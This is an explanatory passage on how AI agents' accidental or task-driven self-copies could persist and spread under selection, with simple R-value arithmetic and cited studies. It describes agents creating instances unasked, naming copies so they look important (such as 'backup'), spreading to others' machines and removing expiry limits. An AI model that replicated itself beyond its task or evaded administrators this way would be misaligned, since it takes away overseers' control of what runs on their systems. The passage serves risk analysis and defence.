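An accidental copy can start a lineage just as well as a deliberate one. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that added instances indefinitely on a user's cluster, but give no details.

The reason for the first copy affects whether copying continues. If an agent copies itself to relieve an overload, the copy has no reason to make another once the load falls, so copying soon stops. But a job such as keeping a service available never ends, and copies that inherit that instruction also inherit the reason for copying, much as Palisade's copies inherited their prompt.

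Some copies can last longer than others before anyone notices them. In the tests with the shrinking service, agents gave their new groups of instances ordinary names, including one that labeled the group a backup. The agents may not have meant to hide anything, but an administrator clearing out unused software might well hesitate to delete a backup.

Suppose a company's agents leave behind ten stray copies a day, and one in ten has a name that looks important. Administrators delete 20% of the ordinary strays each day but only 2% of the important-looking ones. The population eventually settles at 45 ordinary strays and 50 important-looking ones. Important-looking strays are 10% of new strays but more than half of those running, even though no stray has copied itself.

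Suppose that every stray also copies itself once every 20 days, and that the copy inherits the same kind of name. An ordinary stray lasts five days on average, so its R is 0.25 and its line dies out. An important-looking stray lasts 50 days, so its R is 2.5 and its numbers grow. Both kinds are equally inclined to copy themselves, but a variant of the second kind that copied itself every ten days would have an R of 5 and spread faster still. Selection would then strengthen a tendency to copy that began as a mistake or as a way to finish a job.

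Copies might also inherit traits other than names. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this with agents' standing instructions. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite the file containing those instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four different models and tried 30 attacks on each, using web pages with hidden instructions. With the rewritten file, 24 of the 120 attacks succeeded, compared with 35 with the original. The rewritten file made the models somewhat safer, probably because many posts on Moltbook were about security. A file that made agents more inclined to copy themselves could presumably pass between models in the same way.

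Spreading to other people's machines would be much harder than adding instances to a cluster the agent already controls. If an agent tried to spread this way unasked in one job out of 100, and a third of its attempts succeeded (about the rate Qwen3.6-27B achieved against an easy target), it would leave an average of one successor every 300 jobs. It would have to do that many jobs before anyone removed it to reach an R of 1. Current agents might therefore produce an occasional copy while staying well below that threshold.

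A cluster's owner can limit R without knowing why an agent copies itself. In the example with the two kinds of stray, suppose every instance stopped after four days unless a person renewed it. If each stray made a copy every 20 days and nobody renewed it, R would be at most 0.2 for both kinds. An agent that controlled the whole cluster might be able to remove such a limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that individual developers and small teams often give agents this much control, whereas large companies usually restrict what any one program can change.
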